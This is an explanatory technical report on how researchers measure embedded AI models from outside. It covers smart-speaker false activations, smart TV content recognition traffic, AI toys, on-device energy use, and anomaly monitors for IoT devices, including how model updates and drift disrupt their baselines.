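A smart speaker listens all the time for a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". A small model on the device scores the incoming sound, and if the score is high enough, the speaker lights up and waits for a command. It usually also starts sending sound to the manufacturer's servers, where larger models work out what the person wants. A false activation occurs when the speaker wakes though nobody has said the wake word. False activations are among the few mistakes by an embedded model that outsiders can count directly, because anyone in the room can see the light.

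Some wake words cause more errors than others. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of "Anne", which a smart speaker could easily confuse with the common word "and", while "Anastasia" would be safer. The paper proposes a way to calculate how easily a speaker might confuse a candidate wake word with every other word in the vocabulary. It cautions that the real error rate also depends heavily on the detector's structure and training data, so a manufacturer would still have to test the finished speaker.

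### Television for seven speakers

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to seven speakers: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke with Microsoft's Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots from two generations. The television came from 12 series and contained about a million words of dialogue. The researchers played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Invoke was not on sale. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up. The researchers discarded an activation as legitimate if the subtitles contained the wake word within 20 seconds of it.

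In the American test, the Invoke had 54 different false activations, a second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53, and the HomePod had 51. A passage that woke the same speaker in both rounds counts once. Dubois and colleagues' project page gives the Invoke's rate as 0.40 an hour, which is 54 divided by the 134 hours of one round. But the 54 activations come from two rounds, and each occurred in one or both, so the average per round is between 27 and 54, or about 0.2 to 0.4 an hour.

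The paper's best-known figure, 0.95 activations an hour, comes from only about ten activations of the "Echo" speaker during one series, *Riverdale*. It is also the highest rate among 132 combinations of series, speaker and wake word, and with so many small counts, the highest is likely to be partly due to chance.

Most false activations were short, but half of the HomePod's lasted at least four seconds and a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record a sentence or two of a private conversation.

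The rate also depends on what people play. Consumer Reports' *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't* describes early results from the same research group, which set up four Echo speakers with different wake words. The speakers woke falsely 63 times during 21 hours of audiobooks, but 10 times during nine episodes of *Gilmore Girls*. In the later experiment, *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue. A household that speaks Spanish, or English with a strong accent, may therefore have a different rate from the one measured with American television.

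Counting false activations also leaves out a wake-word model's other kind of error, failing to respond to a real command. The word "computer" appeared 60 times in the subtitles but woke a speaker only 12 times. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Amazon may be trying to ignore the word in ordinary conversation. A speaker that ignored real commands as often would be nearly useless, even though it would have very few false activations.

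### The same sound, a different response

The researchers took the passages that had activated a speaker and replayed them ten more times, or twice more for the Invoke. Most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of all the playings. The Google Home Mini was the most consistent, but only 20.7% of its false activations occurred in more than three-quarters of the playings.

A frozen model could behave like this because, as with the camera facing an empty porch, its input is never quite the same. Each time the same digital recording plays, the speaker's microphone turns the sound into slightly different numbers.

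The Echo Dots responded to some passages less often when Dubois and colleagues replayed them three months later. The researchers suggest that Amazon's speakers adapt to the audio they pick up. Chance could explain part of the drop. A passage with a 30% chance of waking a speaker will wake it in both of the first two rounds 9% of the time, and then in only about three of ten later replays, even if the speaker hasn't changed. But the same effect applied to the other brands, which showed fewer sharp drops, so some adaptation by Amazon is plausible. The change could have happened within the speakers, or Amazon could have sent them a new model.

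Comparing the two generations of Echo Dot raises a similar problem. With the wake word "Alexa", the highest rate for any series was 0.38 an hour on the older speaker and 0.18 on the newer one. The older speaker has seven microphones and the newer one has four, but they may also run different models. Researchers would have to run the same model on both speakers to separate these explanations.

### Assistants rebuilt on language models

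These counts are now mainly of historical interest. *Google Home Speaker Review* (Pero, 2026) reports that Google's first new smart speaker in six years runs Gemini for Home, an assistant based on a language model, instead of Google Assistant. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) relays Google's announcement that the assistant now filters out accidental triggers better, but gives no figures. An outsider could check this claim by playing the same hundred hours of television to one speaker before and after such an update.

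However, the test would need a broader definition of a false activation, because Gemini can ask a follow-up question and then listen for the reply without a wake word. A speaker that rarely wakes by mistake but often keeps listening after answering could record more unintended conversation than one that often wakes by mistake but stops listening immediately. Total listening time would be a better measure than the number of activations.

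*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a study from Samsung, gives more detailed recent figures. It uses 3,667 recorded interactions from a commercial voice assistant, of which people had labelled 1,309 as unintended. The recordings show that the problem persists, but they are not a random sample of use, so it doesn't follow that a third of all activations are accidental. In a typical case, a television character says something that resembles the wake word and the software transcribes the next sentence perfectly, but nothing in the transcript shows that nobody was talking to the assistant.

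Saraswat and colleagues added a language model that checks each activation before the assistant replies. At one setting, it blocked 333 of the 1,309 unintended activations, but also 245 of 2,258 genuine requests made in noise or other difficult conditions. They then gave it a memory of past mistakes, which it inferred from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. With the memory, it blocked 533 unintended activations and only 147 genuine requests. At a setting where the model blocked more readily, the memory reduced the share of unintended activations it blocked from 55% to 43%, and the share of genuine requests from 21% to 7%. The results with the memory are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers built it partly from interactions in the same test set.

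Such a filter would make the speaker harder to measure from outside. The speaker could wake, transcribe a sentence and then silently drop it, so a camera might record an activation that a person in the room would never notice. The design also keeps the memory on the device, so if the same television episode were played again, the result might differ and the network traffic would not explain why.

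### Reading encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a device's messages but leaves their destination, size and timing visible. To find out when a speaker was sending audio, Dubois and colleagues recorded each speaker's traffic for a week while it was idle. They then asked it a short question, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", at least 135 times. They set a threshold halfway between the two kinds of traffic:

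X = (A + B) / 2

Here A is the smallest peak during a real activation and B is the largest peak while idle. For the Echo Dots, A was 15.5 kilobytes a second and B was 8.9, so any peak above 12.2 counted as an activation. Traffic and camera detections matched for 95–98% of the Echo Dots' false activations and for all of the Google Home Mini's.

The method failed almost completely for the HomePod. Its idle traffic peaked at 145.9 kilobytes a second, while its quietest activation reached only 6.9, so the threshold of 76.4 missed quiet activations and counted background traffic as new ones. Activations were harder to detect on the HomePod because it sent so much other data to the same servers. Encryption alone can't explain the difference, since all the speakers encrypted their audio.

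Where the method works, it can check the manufacturer's own records. Amazon and Google let users see a log of their recordings, and these logs matched the camera footage almost perfectly. Four false activations were missing from the logs, although the traffic suggested that the speakers had sent audio in three of those cases. The servers may have discarded the audio or left it out of the log, and outsiders can't tell which.

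A language model's network traffic can reveal more than a home speaker's. Some assistants send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the size of each encrypted message reveals the length of each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%. According to the survey, an observer needs access to the network path and a separately trained classifier for each provider, and gets only a probable answer. A home speaker might leak information in the same way if it receives its answers as streamed text, but not necessarily if it receives finished speech.

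### Televisions with recognition on and off

Many televisions use automatic content recognition to identify what is on their screens. The set captures images or sound at short intervals, turns them into a compact fingerprint and sends it to a server, which compares it with those of known programmes and advertisements. The manufacturer can use the results to target advertising.

Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, tested a Samsung and an LG television in Britain and in the United States. Scripts operated each set for an hour at a time while the researchers recorded its traffic without decrypting it. The British sets exchanged these amounts of data with recognition servers:

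| What the television was doing | LG, kilobytes per hour | Samsung, kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a broadcast channel from the aerial | 4,759.7 | 440.9 |
| Acting as a screen for a laptop or games console | 4,296.5 | 204.8 |
| Showing a phone or laptop screen over Wi-Fi | 266.2 | 30.3 |
| Streaming Netflix or YouTube | 264.3 | 8.6 |
| Streaming the manufacturer's own channels | 262.8 | 8.5 |

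The Samsung column covers only the server that Anselmi and colleagues think receives the fingerprints. The LG set exchanged about 18 times as much data during a broadcast as during Netflix. The simplest explanation is that the set sends fingerprints during broadcasts but not while a streaming app is running, perhaps because of copyright or agreements with the streaming companies. In the United States, the manufacturers' own channels also produced heavy traffic. A television can therefore behave differently in two countries because of a contract or a law, and testing its recognition software would not reveal this.

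The traffic is only a rough guide to how often the television captures what is on its screen. According to LG's documentation, its televisions capture an image every 10 milliseconds, but the researchers saw a message only every 15 seconds, so one message could cover 1,500 captures.

Anselmi and colleagues then opted out of tracking in the settings, and all contact with the recognition servers stopped, for both brands and in both countries. Logging out of the user's account made no real difference. The comparison is strong because the set and the type of viewing stayed the same, but the researchers changed several settings at once, including those for advertising and recommendations. They also identified recognition servers by the letters "acr" in their names, so they could have missed data sent to servers with other names. The sets could also have kept capturing images without sending data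 about them to those servers.

Switching a feature off is also a less precise test than changing its model. The opt-out appears to stop the whole chain from capture to upload, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one step. The fingerprint may not come from a trained model, since Anselmi and colleagues describe it as essentially a hash, a short code that a fixed formula can compute. A more precise experiment would replace only the software that recognises the content and leave the upload code running, but only the manufacturer could easily do this.

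### Toys that talk

Toys with built-in chatbots are a newer subject for this kind of audit. OwnYourAI's *AI-powered smart toys* summarises a study in which researchers measured the network traffic of one such toy, Curio's Grok, without opening it. They found that the toy continuously sends data to its servers. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers tests of three others, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and warns that some AI toys listen constantly.

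An Echo Dot's traffic rises suddenly when it starts recording. A toy that streams continuously doesn't show this rise, though the size of its messages might still change when a child speaks. If the size stays the same, an observer can tell from the traffic that the toy is sending something, but not when its model has recognised speech.

The timing of messages can also mislead. University of Basel's *How smart toys spy on kids*, which mostly concerns toys without AI, describes toys that collect data while offline and send it once they are online. A burst of traffic at breakfast may therefore contain data from the evening before. The Basel researchers also found that the Toniebox audio player and the charging station for the Tiptoi pen do not encrypt their traffic securely, which is bad for the families who own them but makes the devices much easier to audit.

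### The cost of running a model

Every inference takes time, memory and energy, so a model affects its device even when nobody sees its answers. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) measured this on one phone, a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, for eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (mostly weights). Each model ran in two compressed formats. In each format, it summarised the same document 30 times, writing at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) each time.

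An app on the phone recorded the battery's voltage and current every tenth of a second. The researchers had also recorded the phone for two hours with its screen on and no task to perform, and they subtracted this idle power from every reading. This amounts to another comparison between a device with its AI running and the same device without it. They then added up the energy:

E = Σ ½ (Pₙ + Pₙ₊₁) × (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ)

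P is the power above the idle level and t is the time of each reading. If P is 4 watts at one reading and 6 watts a tenth of a second later, that interval adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 joules.

The smallest model used about 50 joules per summary and the largest more than 300. A typical large phone battery stores roughly 70,000 joules, so if the phone did nothing else, a full charge would be enough for about 1,400 summaries with the smallest model or fewer than 240 with the largest. The largest models also took well over ten seconds to respond. Ehsani and colleagues consider models of up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for conversation.

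Energy use is a poor guide to which model a phone is running. One of the eight models, OLMoE, has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Its energy use and speed resembled those of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, although it needed more memory than a model with 3 billion. Someone who measured only energy use would probably guess that the phone contained a much smaller model, but measuring memory as well would correct the mistake.

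A model's speed and memory use also depend on which processor runs it. In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) built a small network that identifies 20 tree species from photographs of their bark, and ran it on a phone with a Snapdragon 7+ Gen 3 chip. On two cores of the main processor, the full-precision version took 15.3 milliseconds per photograph and used at most 38.6 megabytes of memory. On the graphics processor, versions of the network took 18.7 to 24.9 milliseconds and used 49.9 to 68.5 megabytes.

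Start-up time differed most. The full-precision network took about 21 milliseconds to be ready on the main processor and 750 to 1,040 milliseconds on the graphics chip. A forester who opened the app to identify one tree would therefore wait about 36 milliseconds with the main processor and at least three-quarters of a second with the graphics chip. Later identifications would feel equally fast on both.

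Software can change the delay more than the chip does. One 8-bit version of the network took 29.1 milliseconds on a single core with basic routines and 6.7 with an optimised library. Using more cores did not reliably help. With four, the standard deviation of the times was 61–121% of the average, compared with at most 3.6% for one or two. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the phone's mixture of fast and slow cores. An outsider might mistake the effect of moving part of the work to a slower core for interference.

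Timing also helped show whether the phone had used a specialised AI chip, which its software did not report. Android has an interface that can pass a model to such a chip if the phone has a suitable one. Through this interface, the network ran within 0.31 milliseconds of its usual time, so Ali and colleagues concluded that no such chip had taken part. Their inference is reasonable, since a different chip would be unlikely to match the main processor so closely.

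### Heat

Running a model heats the phone. Most phones have no fan, so when the chip gets too warm, the phone lowers its clock speed. The next inference then takes longer, and it may also use more energy because the rest of the phone keeps drawing power in the meantime. Suppose an answer normally takes 10 seconds at 5 watts, or 50 joules. If the lower clock speed reduces the power to 4 watts but the answer takes 14 seconds, it uses 56 joules.

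Ehsani and colleagues describe this effect but designed their experiment to avoid it, letting the phone cool for 200 seconds after every run and keeping its temperature between 22 and 28 °C. Their measurements therefore don't show how much longer someone might wait, or how much more battery they might use, when asking ten questions in a row or using the phone in a hot car. The device's timing depends on what it was doing a few minutes earlier, even though the model keeps no record of it.

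Heat could eventually change a phone's answers as well. Ehsani and colleagues recommend that phones switch to a smaller model or write shorter replies when they get too hot. A phone that did this might summarise a document worse on a sunny afternoon than in the morning, and tests in an air-conditioned laboratory would miss the difference.

### One trace, several causes

Outside measurement is weakest when a model runs entirely on the device and its output leads to no action. A security camera that uploads clips of people sends no clip when the garden is empty, when its detector misses a visitor, or when its wake-up sensor never triggers. Someone watching only the network cannot tell these cases apart. Walking past the camera at a known time would rule out the empty garden, and the camera's power use might then show whether it had woken up. If it had, the most likely cause would be the detector,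 though a strict threshold or a size filter could also have rejected the visitor.

Unexpected activity is similarly hard to interpret. A burst of data from a speaker might be a command, a false activation or a software update. Dubois and colleagues could distinguish many of these because they knew what dialogue the television was playing at every moment and had a camera pointed at the speakers' lights. An observer in an ordinary home would have neither. They note that even in their laboratory, they would have needed access to the speakers' internal state, the decrypted traffic and the companies' servers to be certain.

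Researchers can sometimes get this access by breaking into a device they own, but this has drawbacks. Anselmi and colleagues ruled out studying television software directly because they would have had to reverse-engineer or jailbreak the operating system. Android withholds detailed power readings from outside programs, partly because attackers can use them to work out what a person is doing on the phone. Rooting the phone, which gives a researcher full control of it, would lift that restriction. Ehsani and colleagues decided against it because rooting can void the warranty and disable some functions, and may also alter how the phone manages power and heat, which was part of what they wanted to measure.

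## Detection studies: finding anomalies in devices that contain models

When a smart speaker's traffic jumps, laboratory researchers can point a camera at its light to find out why. A security monitor has to interpret the jump automatically, often for thousands of devices. If the third claim about embedded models is right, a monitor that doesn't account for the model inside a device will misjudge the device's behaviour.

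### How a monitor works

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues divide the data a monitor can use into sources outside the device and sources inside it. Network traffic is the main outside source. Almost every device has a network connection and one gateway can monitor many devices, but encryption hides the content and an attacker may impersonate a device. Inside sources give more detail. They include processor and memory use, the calls that programs make to the operating system, and hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count low-level events. However, continuous measurement uses some of the device's resources, the available counters differ between processors, and an attack on the device may also affect the monitor.

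The engineers then turn the measurements into features, which are numbers such as the average packet size. N-BaIoT, a public dataset of traffic from nine commercial devices, has 115 features for every packet. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) lists doorbells, baby monitors, security cameras and a thermostat among the devices. Its attack traffic comes from Mirai and Bashlite, two kinds of malware that recruit devices into networks for large-scale attacks.

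To learn a baseline, engineers often train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the original from them. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic should rebuild normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The average error can then serve as an anomaly score:

score = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a feature, x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value and n is the number of features.

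Finally, the engineers set a threshold. If 99.9% of normal packets stay below it, a camera that sends a million packets a day will still exceed it about 1,000 times. A monitor therefore needs to combine evidence from many packets. CUMAD, the detector proposed in the 2024 paper, does this with a sequential test, which accumulates evidence until there is enough for a decision.

Engineers also have to decide which devices' normal behaviour to use as the baseline. *Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) trains one autoencoder for each type of device in a home and flags a communication only if all of them classify it as anomalous. This should reduce false alarms, but a hijacked camera could go unnoticed if its traffic would be normal for a motion sensor.

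The N-BaIoT dataset contains normal traffic recorded from each device immediately after it was connected. The recordings were meant to cover the device's various normal operations, but they are unlikely to show how its behaviour changes after a year of updates. A detector can therefore do well on this data without being tested on how a device behaves with a new model.

### What the 2021 survey found

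In their survey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues found that 54.28% of the work on detecting attacks used network traffic, compared with 15.38% of the work on detecting malfunctions. These percentages match 19 of 35 studies and 2 of 13, so the malfunction figure is imprecise. They attribute the difference to traffic not being sensitive enough to reveal many faults. Researchers looking for malfunctions more often measured the use of processor, memory and other resources.

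This matters for embedded models because many of their failures are malfunctions. A device's network traffic can look normal after its person-detection model has stopped recognising some people. Measuring resource use might not help either, since an image model usually performs the same calculation whatever the picture shows.

The survey also found that studies were hard to compare, because only 42.85% of those on attacks and 7.69% of those on malfunctions used public data. None of the public attack datasets for connected household devices included measurements from inside the device. Researchers therefore could not use those datasets to study how a model's activity relates to an attack, though newer datasets may have filled this gap since.

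### Two detectors

In *Low-level Anomaly Detection in Embedded Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vitucci, Sundmark and colleagues tested a monitor on an Ericsson baseband unit, which encodes and decodes signals in a mobile phone network. Once a second, a script recorded how much ten features, such as processor load and memory use, had changed since the previous reading. At every third reading, the researchers injected a memory error that the hardware can correct. They collected 180,713 readings with an error and selected the same number without one.

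The researchers used 80% of these readings to train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. They report that it was 99% accurate on the rest, missing 5% of the errors and raising false alarms on 1% of normal readings. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because those error rates would give an accuracy of 97% on equal numbers of both kinds of reading. Unlike an autoencoder, the method needs examples of the anomaly, so it may not recognise a different one.

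A harder test used a board with a real fault, one defective memory bit, which caused five to seven errors an hour. Because the errors were rare, the researchers made up to fifty copies of the readings that contained them, then set aside a fifth of the data for testing. Copies of the same reading probably ended up in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the reported accuracy of 99%.

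On fresh data, the monitor missed well under 1% of the errors but raised false alarms on about 11% of normal readings. At one reading a second, it would raise nearly 400 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 65 would be genuine.

Odyurt, Sapra and Pimentel, in *The Choice of AI Matters*, monitored a small computer board from outside by measuring its electrical current while it loaded and processed images. They cut each recording into phases, such as loading an image, and added up the current readings over the phase. They then fitted a curve to the running total:

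y = b₂x² + b₁x + b₀

Here x is the time and y is the total so far. The baseline, called a passport, is the average curve from healthy runs. A classifier uses the distance between a new curve and the passport to tell normal operation from a faulty cooling fan or an unstable power supply.

This method was 99.23% accurate, while a neural network that received almost unprocessed readings reached 94.85%. Preparing the data for the passports took about 57 hours of computing, compared with less than one hour for the neural network. But the passports can also reveal an unknown fault, because an unusually large distance is suspicious even if the classifier has no label for the cause.

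### Fixed rules and learned components

Vitucci and colleagues base their monitor on the assumption that an embedded system is "consistently reacting to external stimuli based on predetermined design rules", so its use of resources should follow a stable pattern under given conditions. Odyurt and colleagues similarly assume that industrial systems have a narrow purpose and repeat the same few tasks.

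An embedded model does not always break this assumption. A frozen person detector is a fixed rule, and its steady workload may even make the device's resource use more regular. A language model's resource use is less regular because the model runs once for every token it writes, so longer answers take more time and energy.

The device's behaviour after each inference is harder to predict. Engineers can't tell from a camera's design which scenes will trigger an upload, so they have to observe the camera to learn how many uploads are normal. A baseline from two quiet weeks in February won't cover a garden party in June.

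Updates are a bigger problem for the assumption. A newly trained detector may respond differently to thousands of scenes that nobody has tested. The device still follows a fixed rule after the update, but the monitor's baseline describes the old rule.

### A camera with a new person detector

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 identical security cameras, of which attackers control ten. A healthy camera makes 40 uploads a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The company sets an alarm for any camera that makes more than 64 uploads in a day, which is three standard deviations above the mean. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, a healthy camera exceeds 64 on about 0.13% of days, so the 9,990 healthy cameras cause about 13 false alarms a day.

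The company then installs a new person detector that recognises people at greater distances. The average rises to 60 uploads a day, so the alarm threshold of 64 is now only half a standard deviation above the mean. Healthy cameras exceed it on about 31% of days, causing about 3,080 false alarms a day.

The obvious cure is to move the baseline to 60 and the alarm to 84, which brings the false alarms back to about 13. But suppose the attackers send stolen video in a way that keeps each hijacked camera at about 70 uploads a day in total, again with a standard deviation of 8. The old alarm would have caught most of these cameras, while the new one misses nearly all of them:

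| Situation | Alarm above | False alarms a day | Hijacked cameras caught a day, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, old baseline | 64 | 13 | 8 |
| New detector, old baseline | 64 | 3,080 | 8 |
| New detector, new baseline | 84 | 13 | 0.4 |

The result depends on how the attackers behave. If they add 30 uploads to the uploads the camera already sends, the total rises to 90 after the update, and the new alarm catches as many hijacked cameras as the old one did. The new baseline mainly helps attackers who adjust their activity to stay within it.

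Information about the model could solve both problems. If the camera also reported how often its detector had found a person, the monitor could compare detections with uploads. Any number of uploads would be normal if it matched the number of detections, but 70 uploads after 60 detections would leave ten unexplained. An attacker with full control of the camera could falsify the report, so the company would need to protect it, for example by running the reporting code in a part of the chip that other software can't change.

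### Fingerprints that change over time

Researchers have known for years that updates can change a device's traffic. *Machine Learning for the Detection and Identification of Internet of Things* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists upgrades to firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and newly installed extensions among the problems for methods that identify devices from their activity. Recent studies have measured the size of the problem.

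In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) followed 21 types of device in a laboratory for more than two years, including eight smart speakers and displays, two cameras and a video doorphone. They trained a classifier to recognise each type from its encrypted traffic, using data from the last three months of 2021, and then left it unchanged. At the start, its F1 score was 0.974 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's identifications that were correct) and recall (the share of cases it found).

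The classifier's performance began to fall around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. It remained good at recognising six types of device, became worse at recognising 11, and lost and then regained its ability to recognise the other four. For example, a JVCKENWOOD home hub was hard to recognise from February to August 2023. When it became recognisable again, its traffic still differed from the training data but no longer resembled that of other devices.

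These results show that a baseline can go out of date without any attack, but not how often an embedded model was responsible. Azizi and colleagues attribute such changes to firmware, other software and the operating environment, without separating new models from the rest. The Google Nest Mini speaker was among the types that became harder to recognise, and the Philips Hue Bridge, a hub for lights, was among the stable ones. That would fit the idea that devices with AI change more, but two examples are too few to test it.

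The researchers also built a detector for the changes. For each type of device, it learns the usual range of 22 traffic features and flags a flow (one exchange of data) if any feature falls outside its range. On average it flagged 77% of the flows that the classifier got wrong. But in the first six months it also flagged 29% of those that the classifier got right, and this share grew over time.

Many of these false alarms happen because so many features are checked. The researchers set each range to exclude up to 1% of normal values. If the features were independent, the chance that at least one of the 22 would fall outside its range could be as high as 1 − 0.99²² ≈ 20% for a device that had not changed.

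Retraining the classifier every week on all the new traffic almost eliminated the decline, but would require someone to label about 33,000 flows a week. When the researchers could label only a sample, a random sample worked better than one chosen from the flows the detector had flagged, because the flagged flows represented only part of the new behaviour.

### Baselines for each version

One remedy is to keep a separate baseline for every version of a device's software. In *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks*, Andrews, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic from 12 devices for 11 days, during which some of the devices received updates. They turned traffic statistics into small greyscale images and trained a pair of identical networks to judge whether two images came from the same device. They took a drop in similarity between days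 as a sign that the device's software version had changed. The best system was right in 95.83% of tests on unchanged devices and 84.38% of tests on updated ones.

Some updates were easy to spot. A TP-Link smart plug began to use an additional protocol, and a LIFX light bulb stopped sending regular test messages to the router. But an update to a Tapo bulb left the sizes and pattern of its packets unchanged, so no monitor relying on traffic statistics could have detected it. Andrews and colleagues also point out that a device may restart and announce itself to the network again after an update. Some of the change in its traffic might therefore come from the restart rather than the new software.

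One proposal is an online service that stores a traffic baseline for each version. When a device's traffic changes, the monitor checks with the service whether the manufacturer has released an update. If so, it treats the update as installed and learns a new baseline. If not, it warns the owner. This would prevent most of the 3,080 false alarms in the camera example. But an attacker could exploit the rule by waiting for release day, when the monitor would include the attack traffic in its new baseline. The service could reduce this risk by supplying a baseline from clean devices.

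For devices with embedded models, the version record would have to include the model as well as the firmware. It would also have to specify which conversion of the model was used, since Rane found that two INT8 builds of the same trained network can make different decisions.

### Telling the causes apart

Many monitors reduce a device's behaviour to a single score, which discards the information needed to find the cause of an anomaly. *ORCA* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a score for an internet-connected camera, and notes that either a software malfunction or an attack would push it into the alarming range. *IoT-AD* (Zahan, Al Azad and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a defective motion sensor that reports people when nobody is there. An attacker who controlled the sensor could send the same false reports, as could a working camera whose model mistakes a moving branch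 for a person.

Suppose one of the security cameras suddenly makes 60 uploads a day instead of 40. The cause might be an attack, a hardware fault, drift, a model update or ordinary model errors, perhaps because the owner has hung up a coat that the model mistakes for a person. An investigator could separate each pair of causes with one further observation:

| Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|
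| Attack or hardware fault | Reinstall clean software. A hardware fault will remain, while most attacks will stop. |
| Attack or drift | Watch the uploaded clips. Drift should show up as a change in the scene, such as more passers-by. |
| Attack or model update | Compare the installed files with the manufacturer's signed release. |
| Attack or model error | Run the uploaded pictures through a clean copy of the model. A model error will recur. |
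| Hardware fault or drift | Put an identical camera beside the first. If the scene has changed, both will upload more. |
| Hardware fault or model update | Feed stored pictures into the model. A faulty lens or image sensor will not change the scores. |
| Hardware fault or model error | Inspect the unprocessed pictures for noise, blur or missing areas. |
| Drift or model update | Run the old and new models on the same recent pictures. |
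| Drift or model error | Label samples from both periods. Drift should change the mix of scenes, while a coat causes the same mistake again and again. |
| Model update or model error | Run the previous model on the misclassified pictures. If it gets them right, the update is responsible. |

Several causes can also occur together. A manufacturer might update the model in the same week that roadworks divert pedestrians past the camera, and each might add ten uploads a day. Running the old and new models on both weeks' pictures would separate the two effects. Most of these checks require access to the pictures or the model, so a network operator who sees only encrypted traffic could do very few of them.

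A system can provide some protection without identifying what caused an anomaly. Zahan and colleagues built a system that checks whether one device's effect on another makes sense. For example, a motion sensor should not set off a smoke alarm, especially if the alarm then unlocks the front door. The controller can reject such a chain of events and return the devices to their earlier state, whether the cause was an intruder, a broken sensor or a bad model.

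### Logs from inside the model's pipeline

Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, developed a tool that records what happens between the sensor and the model's answer. It logs the model's inputs and outputs, the time each run takes, and readings such as the phone's orientation. Developers then replay the same data through a reference version that they know to be correct. If the results differ, the tool compares the two versions layer by layer, using the typical difference divided by the range of the layer's output:

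relative error = root-mean-square difference / (largest output − smallest output)

If a layer's outputs range from 0 to 5 and typically differ from the expected outputs by 0.1, the relative error is 2%. A sudden jump in this error at one layer shows where to look for the fault. In an 8-bit version of the MobileNet v2 image classifier that gave useless answers, the error jumped at the second layer. When the model ran with slower reference routines, the error stayed below 10% at every layer, so the fault lay in the fast routine for that type of layer, not in the trained weights.

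The tool also found mistakes in the code that prepares pictures for the model. Swapping the red and blue channels lowered the accuracy of several classifiers by 7 to 19 percentage points, and rotating the picture 90 degrees lowered it by 21 to 39. Neither mistake produces an error message. A monitor that tracked only traffic or processor use would be unlikely to detect them, because the device would run the same calculations and send answers of about the same size.

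Basic logging is light enough to leave on, since it added at most 3 milliseconds per picture on two Pixel phones and used about 4 megabytes of memory. Recording every layer took from 14 to more than 100 seconds, so it suits occasional checks better than constant monitoring. Qiu and colleagues designed the tool for developers, who can add code to the app and have a correct version for comparison, while owners and outside security companies usually have neither that access nor a correct version.

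### Drift across a fleet

Evidence from thousands of devices might reveal the cause of a change when evidence from one device may not be enough. Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) built *Nazar*, a system that looks for patterns in unfamiliar inputs across a fleet of phones. After each inference, the phone marks the input as possible drift if the model's highest probability is below 0.9. It sends this mark to a central log with the time, place, device and model version, and the system adds the local weather.

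The researchers explain the analysis with a log of five pictures from an app that identifies animals:

| City | Weather | Marked as drift |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | Yes |
| New York | Snow | Yes |
| Helsinki | Snow | Yes |

Both pictures taken in snow have a mark, compared with one of the three taken in clear weather. The risk ratio for snow is 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3. For New York it is ⅔ ÷ ½ ≈ 1.3, which means marks are also slightly more common there. To check whether snow explains this, the system removes the marks from the snowy pictures and calculates again. Only one of the three New York pictures (33%) still has a mark. This is below the required minimum of 51%, so the system reports snow as the only cause.

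The same method could find a faulty update. If phones with version 2.1 of a model produced three times as many marks as other phones, in every city and kind of weather, the new version would be the likely cause. The method can't identify a cause that the log doesn't record. For example, Hao and colleagues note that the system might report a bad batch of lenses as a problem with certain phone models or places.

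The check on each phone is weak. In a test where half the pictures had artificial distortions such as fog or blur, its best F1 score was 0.73. Marking every picture as drift would have scored 0.67, since it would have caught every distorted picture and been right half the time. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong label for an unfamiliar object, in which case its highest probability doesn't reveal the error.

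The researchers rejected most of the stronger methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs as impractical for phones. Some need examples of drift in advance, a second model or extra calculations that compressed models may not support. A statistical test on groups of more than four answers did slightly better than the simple threshold, but a phone that runs its model twice a day would take days to collect that many.

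Combining many weak signals worked well in the simulations. In seven of eight scenarios, the system grouped the pictures perfectly by rain, snow, fog or their combinations. Adapting the model separately to each kind of distortion raised its average accuracy from 38.7% to 61.5%, although this test assumed that the system already knew the cause. The fleets were simulated and the weather effects were added to existing photographs, so real phones in real snow might give less clear results.

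This remedy could also make outside monitoring harder. In Hao and colleagues' design, a phone may store several versions of a model and choose one according to the weather or location. Two phones with the same software could then behave differently on the same day, so one baseline per software version would no longer be enough.

Drift detectors also don't show whether a change matters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that methods that compare data distributions don't need correct answers, but may detect shifts that don't affect the model's overall performance. Another review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), adds that detecting drift doesn't establish its cause or consequences. To find these, somebody usually has to inspect logs, examine particular groups of cases or label a sample of the model's outputs.

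### Testing the third claim

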